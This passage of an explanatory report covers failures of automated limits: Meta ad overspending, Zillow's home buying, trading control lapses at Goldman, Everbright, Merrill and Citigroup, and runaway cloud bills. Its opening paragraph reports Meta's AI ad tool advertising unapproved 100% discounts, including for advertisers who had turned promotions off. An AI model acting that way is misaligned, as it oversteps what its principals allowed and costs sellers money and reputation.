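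Discounts can fail in the same way. In late 2025 an advertising consultant, David Herrmann, said that an AI tool at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, had advertised a client's goods at 100% off. According to AdExchanger's *Meta’s Ad Platform Is Going Haywire In Time For The Holidays (Again)* (2025), the shop had created codes for sending free gifts, and the tool had apparently picked one up. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s AI ads included unapproved discounts*, reported that Meta's tools were posting offers even for advertisers who had turned promotions off. A minimum price at checkout would protect the seller's money, but not its reputation with customers who had seen the advert.

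### Meta's advertising fault of April 2023

Companies that advertise on Facebook mostly give Meta a goal and a budget, and Meta's software chooses where to place each advert and how much to bid, thousands of times a day. The daily budget is supposed to limit total spending, and the cost cap is supposed to limit what the advertiser pays for each result, such as a sale.

Many advertisers relied on the cost cap to limit spending and set the daily budget far above what they meant to spend. AdExchanger's *This Is What Caused Meta’s Overspending Glitch* gives the example of a brand that will pay no more than $20.80 per sale. On a normal day the ads produce few sales at that cost, so spending stays low. If a celebrity mentions the product, sales rise sharply and the brand wants to keep advertising. A tight daily budget would stop the ads that day, so brands set budgets at 10 or 20 times what they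 expected to spend.

On Sunday 23 April 2023, from about 2 a.m. to 8 a.m. New York time, the cost caps in Meta's advertising system stopped working. With no limit on the price of a result, the system spent until it hit advertisers' daily budgets. Meta's sales staff told advertisers that the problem came at least partly from a product that steers people from web adverts into apps.

One advertiser usually spent $2,000 to $3,000 on a Sunday and had a daily budget of $50,000. By 9 a.m. the account had spent $60,000, with almost no sales or visits. A woman who sells handmade clothes normally spent $50 to $150. Her budget was $10,000 because she had profitably spent more than $5,000 the few times an influencer mentioned her clothes. Meta spent $12,500 of her money, according to her account in AdExchanger's *How Meta Has (Or Hasn’t) Responded To A Major Account Overspend Error*.

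The first report, AdExchanger's *More Than A Bug?*, described campaigns that spent more than double their daily limits. Meta disputed this. Its rules let it exceed a daily budget by up to 25%, and a spokesperson said in Gizmodo's *Facebook’s Ad System Went Nuts and Ripped Off Customers* that Meta had no evidence of exceeding that limit. Both cases above fit Meta's account, at 20% and 25% over budget. So the cap on total spending seems to have held, though it was slightly higher than the budget shown on the settings page, and advertisers still lost the money.

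The advertisers lost the money because a cap on total spending doesn't control what the money buys. The fault also pushed up prices, because campaigns that would normally have spread their bids over the day all bid in the same few hours. The head of Varos called this a "bidding war for nothing". According to Varos figures reported by MediaPost, about 36% of 3,000 advertisers paid at least double the usual price per thousand views.

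AdExchanger argued that a failure of the daily budgets would hardly have mattered if the cost caps had held. That is partly right, because advertisers would still have bought each sale at a price they had agreed to. But an advertiser may have to pay Meta before receiving its customers' money. The cost cap was also never a hard limit. Meta's developer documentation says that the system strives to meet it, but that keeping to it is "not guaranteed".

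The clothes seller would have lost at most $625 with a daily budget of $500, but she would also have missed sales on her best days. She needed a budget that grew only as sales arrived. If it had been $150 plus half of the day's recorded sales, sales on a good day could have paid for that day's advertising. On 23 April, with no sales, spending would have stopped at $150, or $187.50 with Meta's allowance.

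Meta shut down the part of its network that places adverts in other companies' apps while it dealt with the fault. Silicon Republic reported that Meta's status page marked the problem as resolved nearly 16 hours after detection. This was too late to help any advertiser whose budget had run out by early morning.

### Who got refunds

Meta handled refunds case by case and did not notify every affected account. Six agency executives told AdExchanger that they expected to recover half to two-thirds of the day's spending, probably as credit for more adverts. Applicants had to document weeks of normal spending and returns to show that the disputed adverts had produced nothing. The clothes seller sent a short request stating how much she had lost, and Meta rejected it within days. She was living on a line of credit while she tried again.

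The first refunds arrived on 12 May, nearly three weeks after the fault. Search Engine Land's *Meta starts refunding advertisers for overspending glitch* quotes Bloomberg's finding that the amounts were inconsistent and that nobody could tell why some businesses got more than others. Meta apologised for "any inconvenience". Extrapolating from a handful of accounts, AdExchanger guessed that the misspent total was tens of millions of dollars, perhaps hundreds of millions.

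Meta ran the auction, placed the advertisers' bids, enforced their spending limits and collected the money. The advertisers' only limit outside Meta's control was the point at which their bank or card issuer would refuse a charge. This does not show that Meta wanted the fault, which lost it a good deal of goodwill.

### Later faults and looser budgets

Similar faults recurred on 14 February 2024, when Meta's automated tool for shop adverts, Advantage Plus, spent about 75% of two clients' daily budgets in under a couple of hours. The agency that ran the campaigns told The Verge that the price of a thousand views had risen from under $28 to roughly $250 (*Meta’s ‘set it and forget it’ AI ad tools are misfiring*, 2024). A $1,000 budget buys about 36,000 views at $28 but only 4,000 at $250, and the spending stays within the limit in both cases. The agency said that the tool overspent several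 more times in the following weeks and exceeded its cost caps. The agency's refund took almost a month.

In Marketing Brew's *‘It can crush our business’* (2024), a supplement seller said that a campaign that had been spending about $280 an hour spent $6,000 in one hour that spring. Meta denied that faults were becoming more common and said it had reduced disruptions compared with the year before.

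A working price limit can still fail to prevent wasted spending if it applies to the wrong thing. In late 2025, advertisers told AdExchanger that Meta campaigns which normally cost $30 to $60 per thousand views were costing around $10, but the people who saw the adverts almost never bought anything. A cap on the price of a view would have allowed every one of those purchases. The advertisers also found refunds nearly impossible to get, because Meta had shown real adverts to real people.

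Meanwhile the daily budget has become a looser limit. Jon Loomer Digital's *Updates to Meta Ads Budgeting* shows a notice from Meta that raises the permitted daily excess from 25% to 75% in some accounts, with a weekly limit of seven daily budgets. An advertiser with such an account who wants to spend no more than $100 on any day has to enter a daily budget of about $57. A faulty campaign that spent 175% of its daily budget every day could use up a week's money in four days. Google lets most campaigns spend up to twice the daily budget in a day and 30.4 times the daily budget in a month, according to its *Why daily costs might exceed your average daily budget*. On the platform that sells adverts in ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Daily budgets* defines the figure as an average over seven days. These rules suit a healthy campaign, which can spend more on a good day and less on a bad one, but they increase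 the amount a faulty campaign can spend before anyone looks.

### Zillow buys too many houses

Zillow, an American property-listing company, ran a business called Zillow Offers that bought homes directly from owners and resold them. Its offers depended on forecasts of each home's resale price. On 2 November 2021, Zillow announced it would close the business and cut a quarter of its staff.

Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 in the third quarter of that year. Zillow Group (2021) wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had bought homes that quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. That is about $31,000 for each home it bought in the quarter. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported that Zillow was offering about 7,000 homes to investors for roughly $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, so it had overpaid by roughly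 8%. Including other costs, the home-buying division lost $421 million before tax in the quarter, according to Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program*.

Rich Barton, the chief executive, blamed "the unpredictability in forecasting home prices". Ali Wolf, chief economist at the housing research firm Zonda, supported that explanation, telling Builder that "COVID broke our models", meaning those of the whole profession. The company had earlier pointed to a labour shortage, and it did fall behind on resales, but that doesn't explain why it paid too much for homes.

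A company can also lose money when its forecasts are right on average, because owners choose which offers to accept. Suppose half of its offers are $20,000 too high and half are $20,000 too low. If owners accept 80% of the high offers and 20% of the low ones, the company overpays by an average of $12,000 on the homes it buys. If its forecasts drift upwards, more owners accept, so it buys faster when it should slow down. A maximum price per home doesn't prevent this if the company calculates the maximum from the same forecast.

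Zillow's executives, not its forecast, decided how many homes the company wanted, and they planned for growth. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* quotes the company as saying that the business "would only become consistently profitable at scale". Zillow was buying more than three homes for each one it sold. If it had bought only as many as it sold, the same overpayment per home would have cost about $95 million. By this rough measure, the forecasts account for the $31,000 overpayment on each home, and the pace of buying accounts for about two-thirds of the write-down.

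That division may understate the managers' responsibility. Zillow's figures compare what it paid for homes with what it later expected to receive for them, so they don't distinguish homes the model overvalued from homes for which managers, in a hurry to grow, offered more than the model recommended.

Zillow bought about 105 homes a day, a pace people could follow. But it learned whether a price was right only when it resold the home, and by then it had bought many more. A limit on unsold homes would have forced it to wait for that evidence before buying more, but would also have slowed the growth its business plan depended on.

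When Zillow announced that it would close its home-buying business, it held around 9,800 homes and still had contracts to buy 8,200 more, according to RISMedia (2021). It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on homes it had not yet bought.

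## Trading limits put to the test, 2013 to 2025

Zillow could choose whether to limit its buying, but from July 2011 the market access rule, which Knight Capital broke, required US brokers to check orders before sending them to an exchange. Several firms that later lost control of their orders had limits. Staff at Goldman Sachs switched theirs off, and managers at Merrill Lynch set theirs far too high. At Citigroup in 2022, hard blocks stopped more than half of a mistaken $444 billion order and let the rest through.

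### Goldman Sachs lifts its own blocks

On 20 August 2013, Goldman Sachs was running new software that matched its own options orders with those of its customers. (An option is a contract that gives its holder the right to buy or sell shares at a fixed price.) Goldman's orders were supposed to stay inside its own system until a suitable customer order arrived. A configuration error turned them into live orders, all priced at $1. SEC (2015) found that Goldman sent about 16,000 of them to the exchanges in less than an hour, before the market opened. About 1.5 million contracts traded within minutes of the opening.

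Goldman had circuit breakers that blocked outgoing options orders once messages passed a set rate. They tripped, and an employee in "Mission Control", the unit that monitored the bank's trading systems, lifted several. He believed he had the authority to do so, and nobody objected, according to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015). Staff kept lifting the blocks until two minutes after the market opened, according to *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule* on the law blog SEC Actions.

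These blocks measured only how fast orders went out. When one tripped, staff could not tell from the block alone whether the orders were wrong or the limit was too tight for the new software. They could have told from the $1 prices, but Goldman's price checks allowed a much wider range of prices before the opening than during the day. The SEC found that the daytime range would have caught thousands of the orders. Under the European rule that came later, risk managers would have had to verify the blocked orders first.

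Goldman faced a possible loss of $500 million but lost about $38 million. The exchanges, not Goldman's own controls, made the difference by cancelling or repricing many of the trades under their rules for obvious pricing errors.

The SEC also found a fault that played no part in the incident. Goldman calculated only every 30 minutes how much of its capital its trading was using, and had nothing to shut off orders automatically if the total went over the limit. At Knight's average pace, a firm could build up about $4.4 billion of unwanted positions between calculations. Goldman paid a $7 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

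### Everbright's orders all obeyed the rules

Four days before Goldman's accident, a program at the Chinese broker Everbright Securities bought billions of yuan of shares by mistake. It was designed to profit from small gaps between the price of an index fund and the prices of the 180 shares in its index. Ouyang (欧阳) explains in *光大乌龙指* that when the fund costs more than its shares, the program buys the shares, exchanges them for units of the fund and immediately sells the units. The price gap can close before a person finishes typing the orders, so only a program can make this trade.

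At 11:05 a.m. on 16 August 2013, Everbright's trading program malfunctioned and sent buy orders worth 23.4 billion yuan (about $3.8 billion). Everbright completed 7.27 billion yuan of purchases, according to China Daily's *Regulator sets final penalties for trading error by Everbright* (2013), and the Shanghai index rose nearly 6%.

The Shanghai Stock Exchange noticed the problem almost immediately. Its *SSE Q&A on “Incident of Everbright Securities” on August 16* describes dozens of alerts within two minutes. Officials identified Everbright's account at 11:06 and phoned the firm's managers at 11:07. Some managers were out of the office, and others did not know enough to explain what was happening.

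Every order, including the largest at 996,900 shares, met the exchange's limits on price and size, so officials did not stop the trading. They compared the effect to 100,000 customers each placing an order for 70,000 yuan, which would have been legal. The exchange could not have capped Everbright's own trading separately, because the firm's orders arrived mixed with its customers' orders. The exchange relied on brokers and their banks to check that buyers could pay.

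The alerts were also too common to justify drastic action. The exchange received more than 100 a day and passed on nearly 1,000 a year for investigation, or about 4%, assuming 240 trading days a year. Everbright eventually had to cut the power to its machines, according to Caixin's *The Day Everbright Had to Pull Power Plugs to Stop Erroneous Trading* (2013).

The Shanghai exchange let the trades stand, unlike the US exchanges that cancelled trades for Goldman. Its officials argued that a wrong quantity is harder to recognise than a wrong price, because the buyer might have intended it. Errors of quantity are therefore more dangerous for the firm, because it is less likely to get its money back.

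Everbright did not tell the public about the error until 2:19 p.m. Before then, it sold index futures and funds to offset the shares it had bought, and made 87.2 million yuan. CNNMoney's *China Everbright fined for insider trading* (2013) reports that the regulator treated those sales as insider trading. The regulator confiscated the profit and fined Everbright five times that amount, for a total of 523 million yuan ($85 million), according to China Daily's *Everbright Securities faces fines for erroneous trading* (2013). It also banned four former executives from the industry for life.

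### Merrill Lynch sets its limits too high

Merrill Lynch, the brokerage arm of Bank of America, blocked orders above a set size. For one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, it set the limit at 5 million shares, or about 63 days of normal trading. Some strategies had limits of 25 million shares. The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) lists at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014.

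In April 2013, Merrill used the wrong algorithm to sell 381,020 shares of the software company Qualys, and the price fell by 99% in less than two seconds. The previous September, a trader had sent an order for 200,000 shares of Tyco to the market all at once, although the customer had asked for it to be spread over the day. After the SEC began to investigate, Merrill cut its limits of 25 million shares to 50,000. The lower limit would have stopped both orders, which even a limit of 5 million shares would have let through.

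Senior managers of the business units had chosen many of these thresholds, according to SEC Actions' *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*. They had a reason to set them high, since tight limits would have delayed their own customers' orders. Merrill periodically confirmed that the controls worked, but never considered whether the thresholds were low enough to block a bad order. Knight's reviewers had made much the same mistake, though Knight had no such control.

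Merrill paid the SEC $12.5 million, then the largest penalty under the market access rule. Penalties from exchanges brought the total to $15.5 million, according to Fortune's *Bank of America Has to Pay $15.5 Million for Causing ‘Mini-Flash Crashes’* (2016).

### How $58 million became $444 billion

On the morning of 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a client asked Citigroup's London trading arm to sell futures on a world share index. To offset part of the risk, a trader set out to sell $58 million of European shares. Two British regulators later published detailed accounts of what followed, each in a *Final Notice* (2024). The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises conduct in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, oversees the financial soundness of banks.

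A tool that could have built the basket of shares was unavailable, so the trader typed the order in by hand. The screen had one field for the basket's value in dollars and another for the number of units of the index. The trader entered 58 million in the units field. With the index at about 7,684, that created orders to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies across 13 countries.

The trader did check the size, using a field that multiplied the number of units by the index price. But the price feed was down and the software had substituted −1 for the missing price, so the field read −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value.

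At 8:56 a.m. a window opened with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 lines were visible. The full list filled about 40 screens. It mixed 65 hard blocks, which the trader could not override, with soft warnings that a single click would dismiss. The options were "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all", and the trader chose the first without scrolling down.

The window had probably become much less effective as a warning by then. After a small incident on the same desk in November 2020, a trader had said that the window appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits.

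The most useful of the 711 warnings came from a soft limit of $100 million on the basket's total value. This warning was at the bottom of the list, and it stated that the total could not be found, because the limit also depended on the missing price feed. A single missing price had disabled both the trader's own check and the warning meant to catch the trader's mistake. A safer design would block any order whose total is unknown.

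The hard blocks applied to each company's shares separately, with limits of $2 billion and 200 million shares. They removed 58 orders, worth $248 billion. A final window then showed the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent to the trading system | 291 | $196 billion |
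| Refused by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Passed to the selling algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended while selling | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Shares actually sold | parts of 283 orders | $1.4 billion |

The table shows why the regulators' figures seem to conflict. The Prudential Regulation Authority gives $196 billion, the amount that reached Citigroup's trading system. The FCA gives both that figure and $189 billion, the amount left for the algorithm after the system refused seven orders. The system refused them because data was missing and some markets were closed for the holiday, so this $7 billion was stopped more or less by luck. In its press release, the FCA counts the $7 billion with the hard blocks and says that Citigroup's controls stopped $255 billion.

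The algorithm was designed to spread its sales over the rest of the day. In just under 14 minutes it sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of its order, at about $100 million a minute. It set its pace by past average trading volumes, so its own sales did not make it sell faster, unlike those of the mutual fund's algorithm in the Flash Crash. Even so, an index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

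### The limit that New York had

Citigroup's London system had no hard block on the total value of a basket. The equivalent desk in New York had used one since May 2013, and by 2022 its limit was $4 billion. The FCA concluded that a block of this kind would have cancelled every order. Eleven days after the accident, Citigroup added one to the London system, also at $4 billion.

A second control in London blocked any order for more than 95% of a share's average daily trading, but only if the trader sent the order straight to an exchange. These orders went through the algorithm, so they were exempt. The FCA found that this limit would also have stopped the whole basket if it had applied.

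A $4 billion cap is still nearly 70 times the basket the trader meant to sell. If the trader had typed one extra zero, the basket would have come to $580 million and gone through. The cap would have cancelled it only with a second extra zero, at $5.8 billion. A hard cap has to allow the largest trade a desk might want to make, so smaller errors get through unless someone reads the warnings.

Citigroup had also loosened a limit and then not reviewed it for more than two years. Its trading system suspended sales of a share once the price had moved by a set percentage. Staff raised that percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when COVID-19 was causing large price swings. On the day of the accident, the system suspended eight orders, worth $2.4 billion. It would have suspended more at 5%, the level Citigroup restored four days later.

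### Two teams that missed it

The team that normally watched the algorithm's orders was on leave. At 8:48 a.m., eight minutes before the warning window opened, it had handed over to a desk that usually looked after clients' orders. Between 8:56:40 and 8:56:46, the monitoring screen produced an alert for each of the 284 orders passed to the algorithm, all of which were above $25 million. The covering desk did not act on the alerts. As the market fell, its staff called other trading desks and read the news to find out why.

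A separate team monitored trading for signs of a disorderly market. Its software filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts, including those covering most of the value at stake. The team e-mailed the covering desk at 9:31, 20 minutes after the selling had stopped. It got no reply and followed up four hours later.

The trader found the mistake at 9:07, while checking whether a junior colleague had recorded the client's trade. The trader saw that Citigroup stood to lose from a rise in share prices when it should have stood to gain. It took several attempts to cancel the orders, and the selling ended at 9:10:30. Noticing the problem took about ten and a half minutes and stopping it took three and a half, so a faster kill switch would have saved at most a quarter of the time.

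### Audits that scored the controls at 79% and 88%

Citigroup's internal auditors had examined these businesses repeatedly. In May 2018 they rated the controls on share trading 88% effective. In June they rated the controls at Delta One, the business that later made the $444 billion error, 79% effective and those on electronic trading 78%.

The Delta One score seems to be a simple count. The auditors tested 19 controls and judged four badly designed, which leaves 15 out of 19, or 79%. A score like this gives every control the same weight, whether it checks paperwork or blocks a giant order. It also leaves out missing controls. The Prudential Regulation Authority describes no audit finding about the missing limit on a basket's total.

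The auditors did find other weaknesses that mattered in 2022. In August 2020 they reported that nobody in the European business monitored how often traders overrode soft warnings, including those in the system that later produced the 711 warnings. They warned that mistaken orders might get through and disrupt the market. Their scores that year were lower, at 66% and 67% for two reviews of share trading and 61% for Delta One. Of the 31 Delta One controls they tested in November 2020, only three were automatic, and only eight were meant to prevent errors rather than detect them afterwards.

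In January 2021 Citigroup asked its technology team to remove some checks from the router that sent orders to exchanges, because another system already made them. A bug in the change also disabled the router's check for duplicate orders. In May the router began sending orders for one share at about 600 a second. An exchange noticed at 2:27 p.m., and Citigroup cancelled the parent order at 2:45. By then the router had generated 1,066,493 orders, which would have taken about half an hour at that rate. Citigroup's own monitoring had shown nothing because it relied on the check that the bug had disabled.

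The Prudential Regulation Authority had criticised Citigroup's controls in 2019, 2020 and 2021. It accepts that Citigroup fixed a significant majority of the problems its auditors had raised. But the bank tested its systems one at a time and never sent a mistaken order through all of them in sequence. Such a test could have revealed that a basket worth hundreds of billions of dollars would reach the market.

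The two regulators fined Citigroup £61.6 million in total. 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised on the case, describes it as the Prudential Regulation Authority's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules.

### Pausing a whole market

A market-wide circuit breaker limits the damage whichever firm is at fault, but a badly designed one can unsettle traders. China introduced one on 1 January 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes if an index of 300 large companies moved 5% from its previous close, and for the rest of the day if the index moved 7%.

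On 4 January 2016, the first trading day under China's circuit breaker, the index fell to the 5% threshold at 1:12 p.m. and the 7% threshold at 1:33, within seven minutes of reopening. On 7 January it hit 5% at 9:42 a.m., reopened 15 minutes later and hit 7% about a minute after that, so the market was open for roughly 13 minutes that day. Regulators suspended the breaker that evening, after four trading days. Their spokesman said the breaker was not the main reason for the slump, but that its "negative effect" had "outweighed its positive effect", according to Fortune's *China Suspends Market Circuit Breaker After Stock Rout* (2016). Analysts told Fortune that the two thresholds were too low and too close together.

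One explanation is the magnet effect. When a halt seems near, investors who planned to sell gradually over the afternoon may sell everything at once, fearing they won't be able to sell later. If enough investors do this, their selling triggers the halt.

Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, looked for this effect in second-by-second prices of Chinese index futures. As the index neared a threshold, sudden price jumps became more likely, and demand to trade increased while the supply of waiting orders did not. They found no such pattern in a comparison period without the breaker, although the index made a similarly large move then. Near the threshold, ordinary volatility did not rise, and prices were no more likely to fall from one moment to the next. The results are reasonable evidence for a magnet effect, but they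 come from a rule that lasted four days and was triggered on two of them. Earlier studies of other markets disagree about whether the effect exists.

The US had a better experience in March 2020, when the pandemic triggered four 15-minute market-wide halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* reports that prices were more volatile just after trading resumed, but that the halts encouraged buying of the shares that had fallen furthest and helped to stabilise the market overall. Researchers at WFE, the exchanges' trade association, found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts, the opposite of what the magnet effect predicts. The association's members run these circuit breakers, so it has an interest in the result.

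The design of the two systems could account for much of the difference. A 7% fall pauses US trading for 15 minutes, while the same fall closed the Chinese market for the day. Chinese investors had more to fear from being shut out, and after the first pause, a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market.

The magnet effect depends on traders who know where the threshold is and change their behaviour as it gets close. Knight's router and Citigroup's algorithm did not track a threshold or adjust their orders to it. A firm can therefore set a limit close to such a program's normal activity without provoking a rush of orders, though a tight limit will still block some legitimate orders.

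### Kill switches and recent reviews

Since 2018, EU law has required firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch that works on every exchange they use. Exchanges must have one too, so that a firm whose own systems have failed can ask them to cancel its orders. This would have been useful to Everbright in 2013. Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU.

A kill switch works only if someone decides to use it. Citigroup's auditors warned in 2018 that weaknesses in its electronic trading could keep the bank from properly monitoring when staff had used a kill switch and when trading had resumed. In 2022 the trader could cancel the basket within minutes of finding the error, but nobody else at the bank had connected the falling market with Citigroup's own orders.

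The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) looked at how well ten other firms, all trading with their own money, follow the rules. All ten had adequate checks on orders before sending them, and many placed those checks at their own gateway so that a bad order could not leave the firm's systems. Some firms also tested new algorithms with small live trades.

Most of the weaknesses were in how people managed the controls. At some firms it was unclear who was responsible for a limit, and some compliance staff did not understand how the limits worked. Some simulations covered too few market conditions, and firms that bought algorithms relied on the suppliers' testing. Under these conditions, a firm can raise a threshold during a crisis and leave it there for two years, as Citigroup did.

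The review relied heavily on the firms' own assessments and documents, supplemented by data requests and meetings. It does not report any tests that sent deliberately faulty orders through the firms' systems, so its finding that the checks were adequate is weaker evidence than a successful test would be. The FCA said in *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request, that it had required formal assurances of improvement from two firms and had made no further data requests since the review.

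In February 2026 the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, published guidance for national supervisors, the *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. It draws on a 2024 review of the checks that firms make before sending orders. Deloitte's *Mind the Gaps* traces that review to a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets, presumably the one that coincided with Citigroup's sales. The guidance covers testing, outsourcing and the growing use of AI in trading, but it is not binding (CMS, *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*). It treats trading as algorithmic even when a person is involved, if a program decides any detail of the order beyond where to send it (JD Supra, *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*). Citigroup's basket would qualify, because a person typed in the amount but an algorithm decided when to sell.

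## Cloud bills and the argument over hard caps, 2018 to 2026

Since 2011, US brokers have had to check orders before sending them to an exchange. Customers who rented computers from Amazon or Google had little similar protection until 2026. They could set a budget, but for most of them it only triggered alerts. In 2020, a start-up with a $7 budget ran up a bill of almost $72,000.

### How a cloud bill grows

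Cloud companies charge for use in very small units. Google's Cloud Run service runs a customer's program whenever a request comes in. Google Cloud's *Cloud Run pricing* lists a charge for the computing resources the program uses, with the time rounded up to the nearest tenth of a second. *Firestore pricing*, also from Google Cloud, lists a charge for each document a program reads, writes or deletes in the company's Firestore database. In 2020, 100,000 reads cost six cents.

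A cloud provider's software adds machines automatically as a customer's traffic grows. When more requests arrive than the running copies of a program can handle, the software starts more copies. It reacts only to the number of requests, whether they come from paying customers, a bug or an attacker. A program that keeps sending requests to itself therefore rents more and more computers to answer them. A Google Cloud employee wrote in Good Tech Things' *The cloud billing risk that scares me most as a developer* that functions that run out of control this way are "distressingly common across all the clouds".

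The provider counts use as it happens but takes much longer to turn the count into a bill. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* attributes the delay, typically up to a day and sometimes longer, to the complexity of the company's billing systems. Applying each customer's discounts and credits takes some of that time, and Google can estimate costs faster without them. AWS updates its budget figures up to three times a day, usually 8 to 12 hours apart.

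### A $7 budget and a $72,000 bill

In March 2020 a start-up called Milkie Way was about to launch a service for public announcements, and its team wrote a program to fill it with text from web pages. According to the founder's account, *How we accidentally burned $ 72,000 in two hours*, the program first ran on a Google service that cut off each job after about nine minutes. To avoid this limit, the team moved it to Cloud Run and had each copy of the program read a single page, then pass on the links it found as new requests.

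The program had no stopping condition, so if two pages linked to each other, it would go back and forth between them indefinitely. Each visit also triggered requests for every other link on the page. The team had kept Cloud Run's default settings, which allowed 1,000 copies of the program, each handling up to 80 requests at once.

Those copies read from a Firestore database 116 billion times. At six cents per 100,000 reads, that comes to $69,600, or about 97% of the bill. The founder had thought the database was on a free plan and would at worst reach its daily limit, but Google had automatically moved it to a paid plan.

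After a few test requests, the program's logs stopped and the team assumed it had finished. The next day, 27 March, the founder woke from a nap to e-mails about the new plan, the exceeded budget and a declined card. The bill was about $5,000. Five minutes later it was $15,000, and after two hours it stopped rising at just under $72,000.

The program had probably spent most of that money before the founder saw the first e-mail. At its peak it made about a billion reads a minute, which cost $600, but the bill rose by $2,000 a minute in those first five minutes. The extra must have come from earlier use that the billing system was still adding up. The founder also counted 16,022 hours of running time across all the copies. With at most 1,000 copies running at once, the program must have run for at least 16 hours, so the delay in stopping it was closer to a day than to two hours.

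The card's $100 limit stopped Google from collecting the money, but Google still billed Milkie Way for it. When the payment failed, Google suspended every project that used the card, including the product Milkie Way planned to launch three days later. The team turned off billing and shut down the services. Google took about ten days to respond and eventually cancelled the charge after studying a long incident report. The founder had worked at Google for six and a half years but denies using any contacts there.

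The founder estimates that a limit of two copies would have cut the bill by a factor of 500, to about $144. The limit would have slowed the loop but not ended it, so the program would have kept spending roughly that much each day until someone noticed. An alert on the number of requests could also have helped, because Google's monitoring tool sends such alerts within three or four minutes.

### Bills for strangers' requests

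Customers can also run up a bill without running a program themselves. In 2024 Maciej Pocwierz, a software engineer, created a storage bucket (a named container for files) at AWS to test an idea for a client. InfoQ's *Amazon S3 Unauthorized Request Billing Issue* (2024) reports that within a day AWS recorded nearly 100 million requests to save files in it.

The bucket happened to have the same name as a placeholder in a popular open-source tool, so installations of the tool were trying to save files there. AWS refused the requests because the senders had no permission, but still charged Pocwierz for them. AWS let owners make the sender pay, but The Stack notes that this setting did not cover refused requests. Anyone who knew a bucket's name could have run up its owner's bill on purpose. An engineer's quick search found the names of more than 63,000 buckets in public code.

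The Stack gives the bill as $1,300. *How an empty S3 bucket can make your AWS bill explode*, by the software developer Willison (2024), gives the price as $5 per million requests, so 100 million would cost only $500. Other charges or further requests must account for the remaining $800.

The requests continued for at least a day. Tightening access would not have ended Pocwierz's charges, since AWS was already refusing the requests, and an owner could do little short of deleting the bucket. AWS refunded the bill as an exception. Willison called the charging policy broken, and Jeff Barr of AWS replied that the company agreed.

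In February 2024 the hosting company Netlify billed a customer $104,000 for a simple website on its free plan. Netlify charged for the data that visitors downloaded, and one song accounted for 99% of the site's traffic over 30 days. Much of the traffic came from Google Cloud addresses and was labeled as coming from very old devices, such as computers running Windows 98. Netlify's support staff thought it was probably a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a site with requests.

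According to *Is Hosting on Netlify Going to Bankrupt you?*, Netlify first offered to charge the customer 5% of the bill, about $5,200. After the customer's story spread on Reddit, Netlify's chief executive announced that the customer would pay nothing, in a comment that *Netlify billing horror story* reproduces. In a later post, *I am the OP of that $104K bill post*, the customer was still asking Netlify for the addresses behind the requests, to find the attacker.

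The customer learned of the flood from Netlify, after the company had counted the traffic. Support staff were looking at a 30-day total, so the flood could have begun hours or weeks earlier. Netlify normally detects and blocks such attacks, but it missed this one and did not take the site offline when the free plan's allowance ran out. When another customer, alex101, asked about the risk in *Clarification on DDoS Attack Fees and Protections 100k+ charge*, Netlify's staff promised to waive any charges caused by attacks.

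The provider absorbed the whole bill in all three cases, but they are probably not typical. Two of them drew wide attention, and Netlify first asked its customer for 5% of the bill, which a customer with less publicity might have had to pay. *How a 4-Hour Overnight Fine-Tune for My Boyfriend* describes a student who set a £5 alert before an overnight job on Google Cloud and woke up to a bill for £11,550 (€13,600). Even 5% of that would have exceeded the student's monthly stipend of €425.

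### A stop that counts repetitions

In July 2023 AWS introduced an automatic stop that doesn't depend on billing data. It applies to Lambda, a service that runs small programs, called functions, in response to events such as a new message. *Detecting and stopping recursive loops in AWS Lambda functions*, by Puthran, Murari and Shrikhande, gives the example of a function that processes orders. The function should take each order from one queue and put the result in another, but a mistake in its settings sends the result back to the first queue, where its arrival triggers the function again.

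To detect this, AWS attaches a counter to each message, and its software adds one each time the function sends the message on. Once the same chain of messages has triggered the function about 16 times, Lambda stops running it for that chain. Lambda can set the message aside for someone to inspect, and it keeps processing other work. The function doesn't need a person to restart it, unlike a trading strategy that reaches the repetition limit in the European rule.

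If each run takes a second, the loop ends in about 16 seconds and costs almost nothing. The e-mail to the customer can take up to 3.5 hours to arrive, according to AWS's *Use Lambda recursive loop detection to prevent infinite loops*. That would be far too slow if someone had to act on the alert, but the loop has already stopped.

The detection still misses many loops. A loop can run indefinitely if it passes through DynamoDB, an AWS database, or if its function uses an old version of AWS's software library. At launch, the feature covered only two messaging services and functions that call each other directly. AWS later added file storage and another messaging service, and in August 2026 it extended the feature to all of its commercial regions (AWS, 2026).

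The counter also measures the length of each chain but not the number of chains. If a function sends b messages each time it runs, the number of runs before every chain reaches the limit is

1 + b + b² + … + b¹⁵.

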